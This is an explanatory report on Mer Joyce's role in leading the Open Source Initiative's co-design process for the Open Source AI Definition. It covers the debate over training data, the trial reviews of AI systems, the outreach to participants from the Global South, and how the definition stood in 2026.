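# Mer Joyce on openness and participatory governance of AI

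## Who Mer Joyce is and what the Open Source Initiative asked for

Mer Joyce is a consultant in Seattle and the founder of Do Big Good, a firm that specializes in co-design, in which the people affected by a decision help make it. From autumn 2023 to October 2024, she led the public process through which the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, produced the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). The definition sets out what the maker of an AI system must release for the system to count as open source. OSI published version 1.0 on October 28, 2024.

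"Open source" began as a term for software. To release a program as open source, a developer publishes its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, under a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share the program. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the standard test for such licenses, the Open Source Definition. It had done so for more than 25 years when its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, introduced OSI's *Deep Dive* (2024), a report on how open source might apply to AI.

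### Joyce's earlier work

Joyce's background is in political campaigning, research and public policy. She was New Media Operations Manager on Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, according to *Mer Joyce*, her speaker biography for the 2023 All Things Open conference on open source. She led the work on *Digital Activism Decoded*, a 2010 book that she also helped to write. While she held a graduate research fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, she designed a data set on digital activism and oversaw it. She has also worked with organizations including Microsoft, Google VR and the Open Government Partnership. *Open Source Initiative (OSI) seeks to define open source in AI*, Emily Nicholls's summary of a 2024 video interview for the technology outlet TFiR, adds work with the Open Knowledge Foundation and state-level policy projects in Washington State on subjects including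 health and education. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so most of this probably rests on Joyce's own account.

In Capacity Media's *Women leading the charge in open source AI*, Joyce said she got involved in open source AI "by being asked to lead co-design" for the definition.

Her firm, Do Big Good, described its method in its *Co-Design Fact Sheet* (2022), the year before OSI hired the firm. The fact sheet defines co-design as a set of collaborative methods for solving problems with stakeholders "by sharing knowledge and power". According to the firm, an ordinary consultant arrives as the only expert, takes instructions and leaves to carry them out. Do Big Good explicitly declines to provide the "right" answer. It treats the client and its stakeholders as the experts, collects and combines what they already know, and expects the plan to change as their input comes in.

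OSI hired Joyce to organize other people's views of openness, so much of what she has said in public is about how to reach a definition. Her own opinions on what the definition should contain are harder to find, and hard to separate from the position of OSI, which she was representing.

### Why the software definition did not carry over

The second clause of the Open Source Definition requires source code to be the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. This is easy to apply to ordinary software, because a programmer edits text, a machine turns the text into a running program, and anyone who has the text can change the program the same way its author can.

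An AI model is made differently. Developers write code that trains the model on data, and training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the model's output. Nobody writes those numbers by hand. Someone who wants to change the model might train the existing weights a little further, or alter the data and train again from the beginning, and it is not obvious which of these corresponds to editing the source. Maffulli recalled in the Open Source Initiative's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* that at the outset he and his colleagues did not even know what the "program" was in AI. In its final report on the process, the Open Source Initiative said its top objective was to work out what the source code clause means for AI.

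The practical difficulty is that an AI system has many components, and its maker can release some and withhold others. These include code that prepares the data, code that trains and tests the model, and inference code, which runs the trained model. They also include the model's architecture (the design of the network), its parameters, the training and testing datasets, and documentation such as a research paper. A company can publish only the parameters and still describe the result as open. For its list of components, OSI used the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation project. By May 2024 the draft definition came with a checklist of 17 components in three domains, which the Open Source Initiative's *OSI at PyCon US* lists as code, model and data information.

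OSI also had to decide what an "AI system" is. It looked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose 2023 definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Slides from a January 2025 session of the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for people who manage open source work inside organizations, describe that wording as well accepted "(with caveat!)". They add that open source AI needed a definition covering AI in general, not only machine learning.

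### What the board required

At the start of 2023 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had two full-time staff members and a small budget. It proposed a process to its partners that would run through 2024 and finish in 2025, modeled on the one behind version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used free software license. According to OSI's final report, the partners unanimously thought this too slow. They worried that the term would lose any clear meaning in the meantime, and that European regulators would write their own definition without the community.

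OSI's board therefore set a deadline of October 2024 and attached two conditions. The definition had to have the support of stakeholders, including developers, deployers and end users of AI, and "subjects", meaning people affected by AI decisions. It also had to come with current, real examples of AI systems that met it.

The unusual category in the board's table of stakeholders is "subjects", people whom a system's output affects although they never chose to interact with it. Its examples are a person refused a loan and content creators. Software licenses have no obvious place for such people, since they neither write nor use the software. The table also separates those who write licenses from those who regulate them, and people who want to study or modify a system from people who only consume its output, such as a student using a chatbot to write a report.

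The requirements Joyce inherited were hard to meet together. Consulting strangers on several continents takes time, and the board had just shortened the time available. The demand for real examples also limited how strict the definition could be, because one that no existing system met would not have satisfied the board's requirements. Critics later objected to the pace of the process, which was due in part to a deadline Joyce had not set.

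OSI hired Joyce's firm, Do Big Good, in the fall of 2023. The Open Source Initiative's *Mer Joyce*, a profile published during the drafting, describes her as an independent consultant engaged to lead the co-design process, with the title of process facilitator. Maffulli wrote that she brought methods for making decisions "with the community, not for it", which is close to the wording in her firm's fact sheet. He remained closely involved, and OSI's account of the PyCon workshop credits them jointly with leading the process.

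The work fell into five phases, of which Do Big Good managed the last four:

- **July 2022 to December 2023:** preliminary research by OSI, through podcasts, panels and webinars with invited experts.
- **October to November 2023:** workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa on how the four freedoms of free software should apply to AI.
- **February to March 2024:** analysis of four AI systems (Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV) by four volunteer working groups, which voted on the components an open source system must release.
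- **May to July 2024:** review of 13 systems by volunteers, who checked them against the draft definition.
- **September to October 2024:** preparation of a white paper on training data, with a two-day workshop in Paris that Joyce facilitated.

OSI reported three workshops in the second phase in its final report, but five "across the world" in its profile of Joyce. This may be because sessions continued between phases. Hermoni and Edelsohn, two participants, described a December 2023 session that Joyce moderated with Ruth Suehle, where people from AI and open source worked on an initial proposal for the definition.

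### The four freedoms and version 1.0

The workshops started from the four freedoms that the Free Software Foundation, the organization behind the free software movement, says users of a program should have. Participants rewrote these for AI. In their version, people may *use* an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, *study* how it works and inspect its components, *modify* it for any purpose, including to change its output, and *share* it with others, with or without modifications, for any purpose. Permission to study or modify a system is of little use without the necessary components, and most of the argument during 2024 was about which components are necessary.

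Under OSAID 1.0, the maker of an open source AI system must grant all four freedoms and publish what people need to exercise them: the complete source code used to train and run the system, the model parameters, and data information. Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and the maker doesn't have to release the data itself. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developers selected and processed it, and where others can get any data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties. The code must carry an OSI-approved license, and the parameters and data information must come under OSI-approved terms. Explaining the late draft 0.0.9, Maffulli said that people modify a system's code and weights, whereas data is essential for understanding the system but isn't the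 "preferred form" for changing it. He argued that good data information would let another developer remove the non-public data and retrain a new system on fully open data. Critics rejected this reasoning, and training data became the most contentious part of the definition.

### The record of Joyce's public statements

Joyce spoke about the definition often in 2024, but little of what she said survives in her own words. The earliest substantial source is an interview at the Open Source Summit in Seattle in April. Ezequiel Lanza, who promotes open source AI for Intel, wrote it up in Intel's *The Future of AI is Open*, which quotes Joyce on why AI should be open and why the term needs a definition. The text around the quotations is Lanza's. He was also involved in the process, and OSI lists him as a member of the working group on Llama 2.

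He also recorded the video behind OSI's profile of Joyce. The profile includes a short first-person statement, made when the draft was at version 0.0.7 and a release candidate was due in June. The statement repeats several phrases from the Seattle interview almost exactly, including "stable public infrastructure" and "weaving together" different perspectives. The two texts may well come from the same recording, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent statements of her views. OSI wrote the rest of the profile, including its praise of co-design.

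Capacity Media's interview is the clearest source of Joyce's own words. It is a Q&A with four answers, mostly about the absence of women from open source AI and what to do about it, with much less on what "open" should mean.

Other appearances by Joyce are recorded in writing only in other people's summaries. She gave an overview of the process at a workshop at PyCon US, a conference for users of the Python programming language. The forum notice *OSAID at PyCon US* dates the workshop to May 17. An OSI staff member's account of it shares whole sentences with OSI's profile of Joyce, so the wording looks like standard OSI text and isn't reliable as a quotation from her. The account is more useful for the questions participants raised, including why the definition does not require the data itself and who decides whether a description of the data is sufficient.

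The TFiR interview is a video from about August 2024, when version 0.0.9 was open for comment. Nicholls's written summary covers more ground than any other account of Joyce's views, including companies' misuse of the term, regulators' needs, the difficulty of making datasets public, and plans for maintaining the definition. But Nicholls paraphrases throughout, and her wording is inconsistent on data, the most disputed point. She writes in one place that the definition calls for "detailed data information" and in another that it calls for "transparent data". A reader could take the second phrase to mean that the data must be published, which the definition does not require. Readers cannot tell from the summary alone which words Joyce used.

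In September Joyce gave a talk in English on the draft at Nerdearla, a large Latin American technology conference, in Buenos Aires. Nerdearla's page *Defining Open Source AI* (2024) has an abstract of the talk, and OSI published a summary, *Co-designing the OSAID*.

Joyce spoke on a panel at What's Next for Open Source in New York, which the Open Source Initiative's timeline dates to July 11. The program published by All Things Open (2024) lists her and Maffulli as presenting the stable release of the definition together at All Things Open in Raleigh in late October. No account of her remarks at either event has surfaced.

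Some of her writing is easy to miss. *Report on working group recommendations*, a post on OSI's public forum from early 2024, explains in the first person how its author turned the working groups' votes into recommendations. A comment further down the thread explains where the cut-off fell, and a critic's later post, *We heard you*, quotes that comment and attributes it to "@Mer". OSI's final report also contains a stray note about photographs from the Paris workshop, initialed "MJ" and dated October 16, 2024, which suggests that Joyce drafted at least some of the section on co-design. The report is written on OSI's behalf, though, and doesn't identify which sentences are hers.

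OSI's press page lists the Capacity Media interview under November 21, 2024, soon after the release. Searches have found no later talk, interview or post by Joyce from 2025 or 2026 on the definition or on AI more generally, so it is unknown whether she has since changed her mind. OSI's staff explained the finished definition in public, as its community manager Nick Vidal did in Intel's *The Open Source AI Definition*.

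## Joyce's case for a shared definition of open AI

Joyce said people were already using the term "open source AI" in different ways. "There's no stability, there's no consistency," she said in the April 2024 interview that Intel published. She wanted the term to have one public meaning everyone could rely on, as "open source" has for software.

Joyce's argument rests on the premise that open AI is worth having. In the same interview, she called AI "an incredibly powerful tool" and said OSI wanted it to be accessible and transparent. A 2024 talk proposal under her name, which the Indian group FOSS United turned down, says open source removed barriers to studying, using, modifying and sharing software, and argues that AI needs the same freedoms. Neither text addresses the objection that a powerful model is easier to misuse when anyone can download it, although Lanza mentions it elsewhere in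 his article. OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* calls the regulation of responsible AI "a separate conversation".

According to the TFiR summary, Joyce also said the lack of an accepted standard caused confusion and allowed open washing, in which a company markets a proprietary system as open source. The summary doesn't name a company, but in All Things Open's *For the good of us all*, Maffulli called Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 perhaps the most prominent case, because Meta described them as open source while its licenses restricted their use. Mark Collier of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, who took part in the process, described a second form of the problem, in which companies call a model open source simply because people can download its weights.

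She also thought the matter was urgent because of two pieces of legislation, the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. Cailean Osborne, a member of the working group on the Pythia model, wrote in a comment printed in the Open Source Initiative's final report that the AI Act sets requirements and exceptions for providers of open source AI without defining the term. A company that can call its model open source might therefore escape some obligations. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but the AI Act was already law.

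Joyce's answer was a definition that policymakers could use by October 2024 and that OSI would keep updating as the technology changed. Those aims are in tension, because it is hard to base a law on a text that keeps changing. OSI planned for its AI committee to suggest revisions every quarter, yet in December 2026 its website still presented version 1.0 as current.

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with software. Maffulli noted that the Open Source Definition dates from a time when few people were paying attention, so nobody had to persuade large companies to give up a meaning that already suited them. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had to do that for AI. People at Joyce's PyCon workshop in May 2024 asked what incentive a company would have to adopt the definition and whether it would have any legal weight. OSI recorded their questions but not her answers.

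### What a maker would have to release

In the TFiR interview, Joyce named open weights, open code and detailed data information, the three things version 1.0 later required. According to Nicholls, she said the three together let others replicate a system or build a similar one.

The data information clause, which BigDATAwire (2024) quotes in full, allows for data that others would have to pay for. OSI's FAQ sorts training data into four classes. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) uses the same classes and gives the first three examples below.

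| Class of data | Example | What OSI's FAQ asks of the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | OpenStreetMap | Share the data |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | Say where to get it |
| Obtainable: others can get it through a license, subscription or permission | ImageNet, a collection of labeled images | Say where to get it |
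| Unshareable: the maker cannot lawfully pass it on | Patient records | Describe it in detail |

The first row goes further than the clause BigDATAwire quotes, which requires a list of public data but not the data itself. Sam Johnston, a Debian developer and one of the definition's most persistent critics, complained that OSI divides data into four categories "only to accept any data, or none".

The Open Source Initiative's *How we passed the AI conundrums* gives a medical example of an acceptable release. Suppose a company trains a model to find bone cancer in X-rays. It releases the weights, the code and a full description of the images, but privacy law prevents it from releasing the images themselves. A developer at a hospital can use the model without asking permission. She can read how the company chose and labeled the images, train the model further on her hospital's X-rays, and give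 the result away. If she has enough X-rays, she can also use the company's code to train a new model from scratch that should work about as well.

Suppose the model often misses tumors in children. The developer can discover this through testing, and more training on children's X-rays may help. She might learn from the description that the company had few images of children. But if the company's doctors mislabeled some of those images, she can't find them, correct the labels and train the same model again. She also can't check the company's description against the data. Her new model would have its own faults, and she wouldn't learn much from it about what went wrong in the first one.

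### The objection that a model needs its data

To many critics, a developer in that position doesn't really have the freedom to study or modify the system. A contributor to Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, made this argument in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, a mailing list message from shortly before the release. The writer imagines an open source model that starts inserting advertisements into its answers. Anyone could remove a pop-up advertisement from ordinary software by deleting the code behind it and recompiling the program, but the writer argues that only the company that holds the training data can diagnose the model's problem and produce a clean version. Everyone else can build on top of the model but can't repair it, and the hidden dataset protects the company's monopoly.

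This objection is a little overstated, because an outsider with the weights can train a model to stop showing advertisements. But the outsider would be suppressing the behavior without knowing where it came from, and would have trouble telling whether it was gone. The objection is strongest for the purposes Joyce gave for openness, since it is hard to call a system transparent if nobody outside the company can trace its behavior to its source.

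Other critics thought AI didn't need a new definition. In *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, Cassel (2024) interviewed Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and co-founded OSI. Perens regards training data as the source code of an AI system. He thought the original definition already covered AI, and that OSI only needed to publish a procedure for applying it. He also warned that a separate definition for AI would invite others, perhaps eventually one per company. The industry analyst Stephen O'Grady, by contrast, argued that people shouldn't extend the term "open source" to AI at all.

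### OSI's reply

OSI's defense of data information, made by Maffulli and in its published explanations, is mainly legal. Maffulli pointed out that European copyright law has exceptions that let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. Requiring the full dataset would push developers either to break the law or to give up data that their proprietary competitors can use. OSI adds that the public domain differs between countries, so a developer may be confident of using a dataset at home but unable to promise the same right to anyone abroad. Privacy law protects medical records, and much Indigenous knowledge has protections that don't fit open licenses. OSI argues that requiring all the data would have made open source AI a tiny niche with no place in medicine.

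OSI also compares withheld data to the proprietary parts of a computer on which open source software runs. The text editor Emacs is open source even on a Mac, where building it requires Apple's proprietary compiler and libraries. The comparison is not very convincing, because all of Emacs's own code is available and the missing parts lie outside the program, whereas training data shapes the model itself. In OSI's bone cancer example, the company also supplies "an anonymized sample" of its images, which would help the developer considerably, but the data requirements in version 1.0 don't include one.

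The legal argument is better, though it doesn't settle what to call a system whose training data is withheld. The Free Software Foundation accepts that there can be good moral reasons to withhold medical data. Cassel reports its conclusion that using a system trained on such data may be ethically excusable, but the system is still not free. OSI would rather count the system as open source, so that people working under those legal limits can take part. The prediction about a niche was open to challenge even in 2024. Two weeks after the release, the French company Pleias published a dataset of more than two trillion tokens (word fragments) of permissively licensed text, and the research institute Ai2 was already releasing language models with their training data.

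Joyce's own view of withheld data is hard to establish. Nicholls writes that Joyce discussed the difficulty of making datasets public and wanted principles broad enough to exclude nobody from open source AI. Both points are compatible with OSI's reasoning, but they don't show that she shared all of it.

### The trial on 13 systems

Leaving out the data carried an obvious risk of letting in the very systems that had prompted complaints of open washing. OSI tested this when volunteers reviewed 13 self-described open systems against drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8. The Open Source Initiative reported these results:

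- **Passed:** Pythia, OLMo, T5, and LLM360's two models, Amber and CrystalCoder.
- **Would pass with different license terms:** BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon.
- **Failed:** Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral.

The models that failed lacked required components, and OSI says in its FAQ that incompatible legal terms were also a reason. The result supports OSI on a narrow point, because it shows that a definition can exclude Llama 2 without requiring its training data. Tarkowski describes critics who feared that other models with undisclosed data, such as Google's Gemma, might qualify, and the result doesn't address that concern.

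The trial was also less complete than it appears from the list. Most volunteers couldn't finish because they couldn't find the documents they needed to check each component. OSI lists reviewers but no results for Arctic, OpenCV and Viking, and a result but no reviewer for StarCoder2. It tried to have at least one unaffiliated person review each system, but LLM360 certified its own models, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for EleutherAI, which made Pythia. All the reviewers worked from drafts of the definition, not version 1.0. OSI says the results "are not certifications of any kind".

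OSI concluded that it should keep certifying licenses, as it does for software, but not certify individual systems. It reasoned that the makers are best placed to list their components and the legal terms for each. This is sensible given what the volunteers went through, but it leaves a gap in Joyce's argument about regulation. Someone at PyCon had asked who decides whether a maker's information about its training data is "sufficient", and under this arrangement OSI does not make that decision. A regulator relying on the definition would have to judge each system itself or take the maker's word.

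### The Paris workshop

The dispute over data led OSI to hold the Paris workshop, which Joyce facilitated on October 10 and 11, 2024. Participants discussed how to design, license and regulate training datasets. The final report gives the number of experts as 18, from 15 countries, while OSI's *Open Data and Open Source AI* gives it as 20. Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank, had circulated a draft paper in September. On the first day, participants wrote proposals on sticky notes for each of the four classes of data and voted on priorities. On the second day, they worked out detailed proposals in small groups.

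The workshop came too late to change the definition, which OSI released 17 days later, and OSI described the two as independent. The white paper followed on January 22, 2025, and takes no position on whether an open source system must include its data. Tarkowski writes that people broadly agree on the need for data transparency, but that the openness of the datasets "remains unresolved". The participants concentrated on open and public data and gave less attention to the obtainable and unshareable classes, which make the dispute difficult.

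Most of the paper is about increasing the supply of data that people can share fairly. It recommends two changes. One is to treat data as a commons, with rules that suit each kind of data. For example, a community could share recordings of its language on condition that it benefits from the results. The other is to involve groups besides AI developers, including libraries, rights holders and the people the data describes. Tarkowski admits that few data commons have worked in practice and fewer still have grown large.

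The practical proposals fall under six headings:

- **Preparation:** record where data came from, and anonymize and label it properly before release.
- **Preferences and licensing:** give creators and communities finer ways to say how others may use their work in training.
- **Stewardship:** fund institutions to maintain datasets and manage access to them.
- **Environment:** share data to avoid collecting it repeatedly.
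- **Reciprocity:** return some of the value to those who supplied the data, perhaps through data cooperatives or levies.
- **Public policy:** require more transparency about training data, and use government purchasing to support open datasets and open source AI.

### Where the definition stands in late 2026

Two years after the definition's release, prominent models rarely meet the standard that Joyce helped to produce. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the "data recipe" that OSI asks for. Fully open systems do exist, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Confusion about the terms persists even in Mozilla's report, where a chart explains "the OSI definition" by listing the ten points of the older definition for software.

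Smaller developers often omit basic legal terms. Gabriel Toscano, then a master's student at Duke University, studied about 20,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. He reported in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* that nearly 60% of the models labeled "open" had no license, so users couldn't tell what they were allowed to do. He also found a growing number of custom licenses that borrow the language of the four freedoms but restrict use, such as Qwen's, which limits use in products with more than 100 million active users. The percentage is approximate because his search picked up some irrelevant models, but it shows that the inconsistency Joyce complained of continued a year after the release.

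Opinion on the definition remains divided. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) states that the definition "did not gain support" and that people now speak of "open weight" models instead. However, at least 20 organizations had endorsed the definition by December 2024, and OpenUK is not a neutral observer, because its chief executive opposed the definition that year. But the vocabulary has changed. When technology companies wrote to the US government in July 2026 to oppose early restrictions on open models, they titled their letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", according to *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics. The new term removes some of the confusion, since a company that says "open weights" makes no promise about code or data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (August 2026) also treats open weights and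 open source AI as separate categories.

OSI hasn't given up on the definition. It held its first public Open Source AI Salons in 2026, and on December 1 it published *ATO 2026* (2026), about a talk on the state of open source AI by Toscano, now its Open Source AI Fellow. According to the talk's abstract, in *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026*, it would present evidence on who builds these systems and on their data and licenses. The abstract also described open source's growing prominence as "breathing new life" into debates about standards. Data is still the hardest part. O'Grady wrote in RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026) that there was no consensus on data licenses, or even on who should decide.

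The main alternative to a single definition is to describe how open each part of a system is. *The Model Openness Framework*, the source of OSI's list of components, already sorted models into three classes. Mark Surman presented a newer framework in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published on August 20, 2026. It came from more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts whom Mozilla and Columbia University first brought together in 2024. The framework treats openness as a gradient, so a system can have open weights and closed data, or open code and poor documentation. It deliberately sets no correct level of openness, and its approach to safety is to judge the whole deployed system instead of the weights alone.

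Mozilla's foundation endorsed OSI's definition in 2024, and the two approaches can coexist. A developer can learn more from a gradient than from a definition about what she can do with a particular model. But a law that exempts open source AI must specify where the exemption begins. Joyce wanted a shared definition to set that point, whereas the framework leaves it to lawmakers.

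## How Joyce sought out people usually left out

Joyce expected the definition to have a global impact and told Capacity Media that it therefore needed "global input". Open source participants are usually a much narrower group. The same article cites Oregon State University research that found women wrote only 8.27% of the content on open source projects' mailing lists.

Joyce doesn't focus on the "pipeline" explanation for such numbers, which she said she hears a lot: too few women train for technical work, so few are available later. She thinks the talent already exists and organizers overlook it, so her job as a co-designer is to find the people who are being excluded and invite them. "It's not rocket science," she said. She also said "you have to be intersectional", which means considering race, region and gender identity together. She named women of color, women from the Global South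 and trans women. An organizer who invited only white American women would bring in more women but still miss most of the people in these groups.

When asked to name her open source hero, Joyce chose two women working in India, Smita Gupta and Tarunima Prabhakar. Gupta's project, OpenNyAI, develops tools for people dealing with the law and the courts. Prabhakar, who had already spoken in OSI's webinar series in 2023, works on Tattle, which builds tools and datasets for responding to false and harmful content online.

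Two other women in the article described obstacles that an invitation doesn't remove. Connie Yang, a data scientist at the consultancy DesignMind, pointed out that people do open source work unpaid and outside working hours, which is especially hard for new mothers. Priya Shivakumar of Lightning AI saw the shortage of women as part of a wider one in engineering and wanted to reach girls at school. Joyce's approach suited her deadline better, since no school program could have helped her fill four working groups by February 2024. But Yang's point also applied to Joyce's process, which relied on volunteers.

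### How the outreach worked

Joyce and her colleague Kayla Cody-Lushuzi recruited people who answered public calls on the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) forum and mailing list, and also approached groups that such calls tend to miss, according to OSI's final report. In sub-Saharan Africa they contacted organizations such as Women in Machine Learning and Data Science (WiMLDS). Three working group members came from WiMLDS chapters in Accra, Ghana, and Gaborone, Botswana. OSI says that everyone who volunteered for a role got one.

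The first workshops took place in person, and some stakeholders complained that this excluded anyone who couldn't attend. After one more session in San Jose, the working groups met entirely online. The complaints were also one reason OSI sought a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which paid for outreach around the world.

The direct approaches seem to have made a difference. The final report lists nine of the 32 working group members under African countries. When OSI later used a public call to recruit volunteers to review AI systems, seven new people joined the process, all listed under the United States, Spain or Belgium. Seven is a small number, but the pattern fits Joyce's view that an organizer has to go and find people.

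Keeping them involved was harder. Only one of the nine African members went on to review a system, compared with 13 of the other 23. The lists don't include reasons, although one of the nine has given hers.

### Rahmat Akintola's route to Dakar

The Open Source Initiative's favorite example of the outreach is Rahmat Akintola, program lead of the WiMLDS chapter in Accra. In *Rahmat Akintola*, an interview OSI published during the process, she said she started contributing to open source after a hackathon at PyCon Africa in 2019, when she was new to web development. She later lost her job and joined WiMLDS, which was looking for volunteers, and her work there got her interested in AI.

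Akintola heard about the definition when the organizers contacted communities including hers. She joined the working group on OpenCV, a library of computer vision software, because she was already using it. The group considered which components, including datasets, had to be open. She then missed the review of AI systems because she was busy with her chapter's mathematics boot camp, but she followed the discussions.

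Joyce later emailed Akintola to offer her a chance to speak about open source AI at Deep Learning Indaba, a major African machine learning conference, held in Dakar in September 2024. She had applied to attend and been turned down. Akintola's slides were similar to ones Joyce had used for Open Source Community Africa, probably at the online event announced in the group's *Community Webinar*. At the conference, Akintola met academics and got advice about applying for a master's degree or a PhD. Her chapter later endorsed version 1.0.

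The story supports Joyce's argument about overlooked talent quite well. Akintola was already active in open source and AI, and the conference had no place for her until Joyce found one. The story is weaker evidence that Akintola helped shape the definition. OSI presents her progress from working group member to public advocate as the purpose of co-design, but in Dakar she was explaining a draft with a presentation based on Joyce's. The accounts also differ slightly. According to OSI's final report, she volunteered to give the talk, whereas she remembers an unexpected offer.

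Akintola said the process taught her about the legal side of AI, which she had never really considered. She thought AI should be open "to an extent" and that the next step in Africa was to make more people aware of the definition.

### Who took part

The Open Source Initiative published three sets of demographic figures. Those in its profile of Joyce and in Maffulli's article for All Things Open describe the working groups. Those in the final report cover all the volunteers, who numbered more than 50.

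| Measure | Working groups, profile of Joyce | Working groups, Maffulli's article | All volunteers, final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of color | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 40% |
| Black | 30% | 37% | Not given |
| Born outside the US | 75% | Not given | Not given |
| Women, trans or nonbinary | 25% | 28% (women or nonbinary) | Over 30% |

The two sets of figures for the working groups are close. With 32 members, 30% is about ten people and 37% is about twelve, so a couple of late arrivals or corrections would explain the difference.

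The final report lists a larger group, made up of the 32 working group members, the seven people who joined as reviewers, and 14 outside experts who attended only the Paris workshop on training data. That makes 53, which is probably where "50+" comes from. Adding reviewers from the United States and Europe would lower the share of people of color. The higher share of women, trans and nonbinary people may be due to the Paris participants, but OSI doesn't break the figures down.

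The final report lists 13 of the 32 members under countries in Africa, Asia or Latin America, 12 under Europe or Canada, and seven under the United States. "Born outside the US" is a poor measure of how global the groups were, because it includes Europeans. Even the listed countries overstate how far members were from the usual institutions, since the country is sometimes where a person comes from. Mo Zhou, listed under China, was at Johns Hopkins University, and Ignatius Ezeani, listed under Nigeria, was at Lancaster University in England as well as a Nigerian university.

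OSI also estimated that 31% of the volunteers developed open source AI, 46% deployed it and 90% used it. It counted nearly all of them as "subjects", the board's term for people affected by AI without choosing to use it, because AI systems use their data. Almost anyone with an internet connection would count as a subject by that standard, so the estimate doesn't show whether the process included people in the situations the board had in mind, such as someone refused a loan.

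### Whether participation brought influence

These figures don't measure influence on the definition, which matters because OSI made a strong claim about power. In its final report, OSI wrote that experts and activists from the Global North had previously held "disproportionate power" in deciding what was right for open source, and that a global consultation departed from this.

One example is the November 2023 workshop in Addis Ababa for members of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed initiative that promotes open technology for public benefit. About 40 people, mostly policymakers and people in charge of products, commented on the draft in seven groups. According to the Open Source Initiative's *DPGA members engage in Open Source AI Definition workshop*, most groups wanted to add ethical principles. One suggestion was a fifth principle to "do no harm", and one group wanted to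 limit sharing and use to responsible purposes. Another thought AI needed new verbs, such as "train" and "evaluate", besides use, study, modify and share.

Version 1.0 has no such principle and kept the original four verbs. OSI's representative closed the workshop by explaining that ethical questions depend heavily on context and belong in a project's governance and policies. This is reasonable, and a limit on use would have contradicted the freedom to use a system for any purpose. But it means OSI had settled the most important question, whether four freedoms were enough, before the participants arrived, and they could only improve the wording.

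The alliance later endorsed the definition but did not adopt its position on data. According to DEVOPSdigest's *Can We Move Forward with the Open Source AI Definition?*, the alliance will still require published training data before it recognizes an AI system as a digital public good.

The working groups' votes are less clear evidence of the same thing. All nine African members were in the BLOOM and OpenCV groups. By Sam Johnston's count in *We heard you*, those two groups cast 21 of the 28 votes for requiring training data, which OSI did not require. But they also had 18 of the 32 members, and group totals don't show how the African members voted.

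OSI's own example of influence is modest, because it concerns how OSI described its method rather than the rules for AI. OSI's final report credits its description of co-design to Maria Cruz, an Argentine open source strategist who suggested it at a workshop in Buenos Aires.

Deshni Govender, a participant who works in South Africa for a German development program on AI, explained why a broader process was needed. She said in the Open Source Initiative's *Deshni Govender* that a minority of countries set AI's course "without global voices". If only a few people defined "open", she argued, the word would be hypocritical. She pointed out that African communities pass on much of their culture through stories, art and dance, and that little of it is in digital form or in English. Outsiders therefore build systems for these communities without involving them. She hoped a definition would expose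 companies that take data from poorer countries and return nothing, and that those companies would face consequences. The four freedoms don't do this, since they let anyone use a system for any purpose without giving anything back.

David Manset of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, made a more practical case in the Open Source Initiative (OSI) piece *David Manset*. He said that low- and middle-income countries have few resources and little representation in how AI is trained, and that open systems would give them cheaper technology they could adapt. He also wanted them to have a working example to build on. OSI lists Manset under France, and he spoke about these countries as someone who works with them.

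Cailean Osborne, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, came closest to judging Joyce's work. In the Open Source Initiative's *Cailean Osborne*, he praised her and Maffulli for keeping up momentum among volunteers around the world who had "(strong) opinions", and said he found the disagreements most interesting. His own definition of open source AI hardly changed. Osborne had also helped develop the Model Openness Framework, which supplied the list of components the working groups voted on, so the new people were voting on an agenda that came largely from existing experts.

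All four accounts come from a series that OSI published to introduce people involved in the process, so they are likely to be more favorable than average. They are good evidence that people valued taking part, but they include no example of a provision in the definition that exists because of Joyce's outreach.

### Objections about access and selection

Moving online removed the cost of travel but created other difficulties. No hour is convenient for a group spread across the United States, Europe and Korea. Seo-Young Isabelle Hwang of Samsung, in South Korea, wrote cheerfully about sometimes getting up at 2 a.m. for a call. Members could also contribute on the forum, but its discussions were in English. In a continuation of the *We heard you* thread, a Japanese participant who speaks no English described translating every draft, along with American and European laws, before joining the discussion.

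Another person in that thread complained that the discussion had begun on a closed mailing list. In late 2023 this person asked for documentation of the process and people's roles, and was told that transparency was not a priority. The Japanese participant agreed that the early process was probably neither democratic nor transparent, but noted that the drafts had been public and was satisfied with the later openness. OSI didn't ask participants in the first workshops to share their names and affiliations publicly, so outsiders can't check who rewrote the four freedoms for AI. OSI called this an "omission in transparency" and corrected it in later phases.

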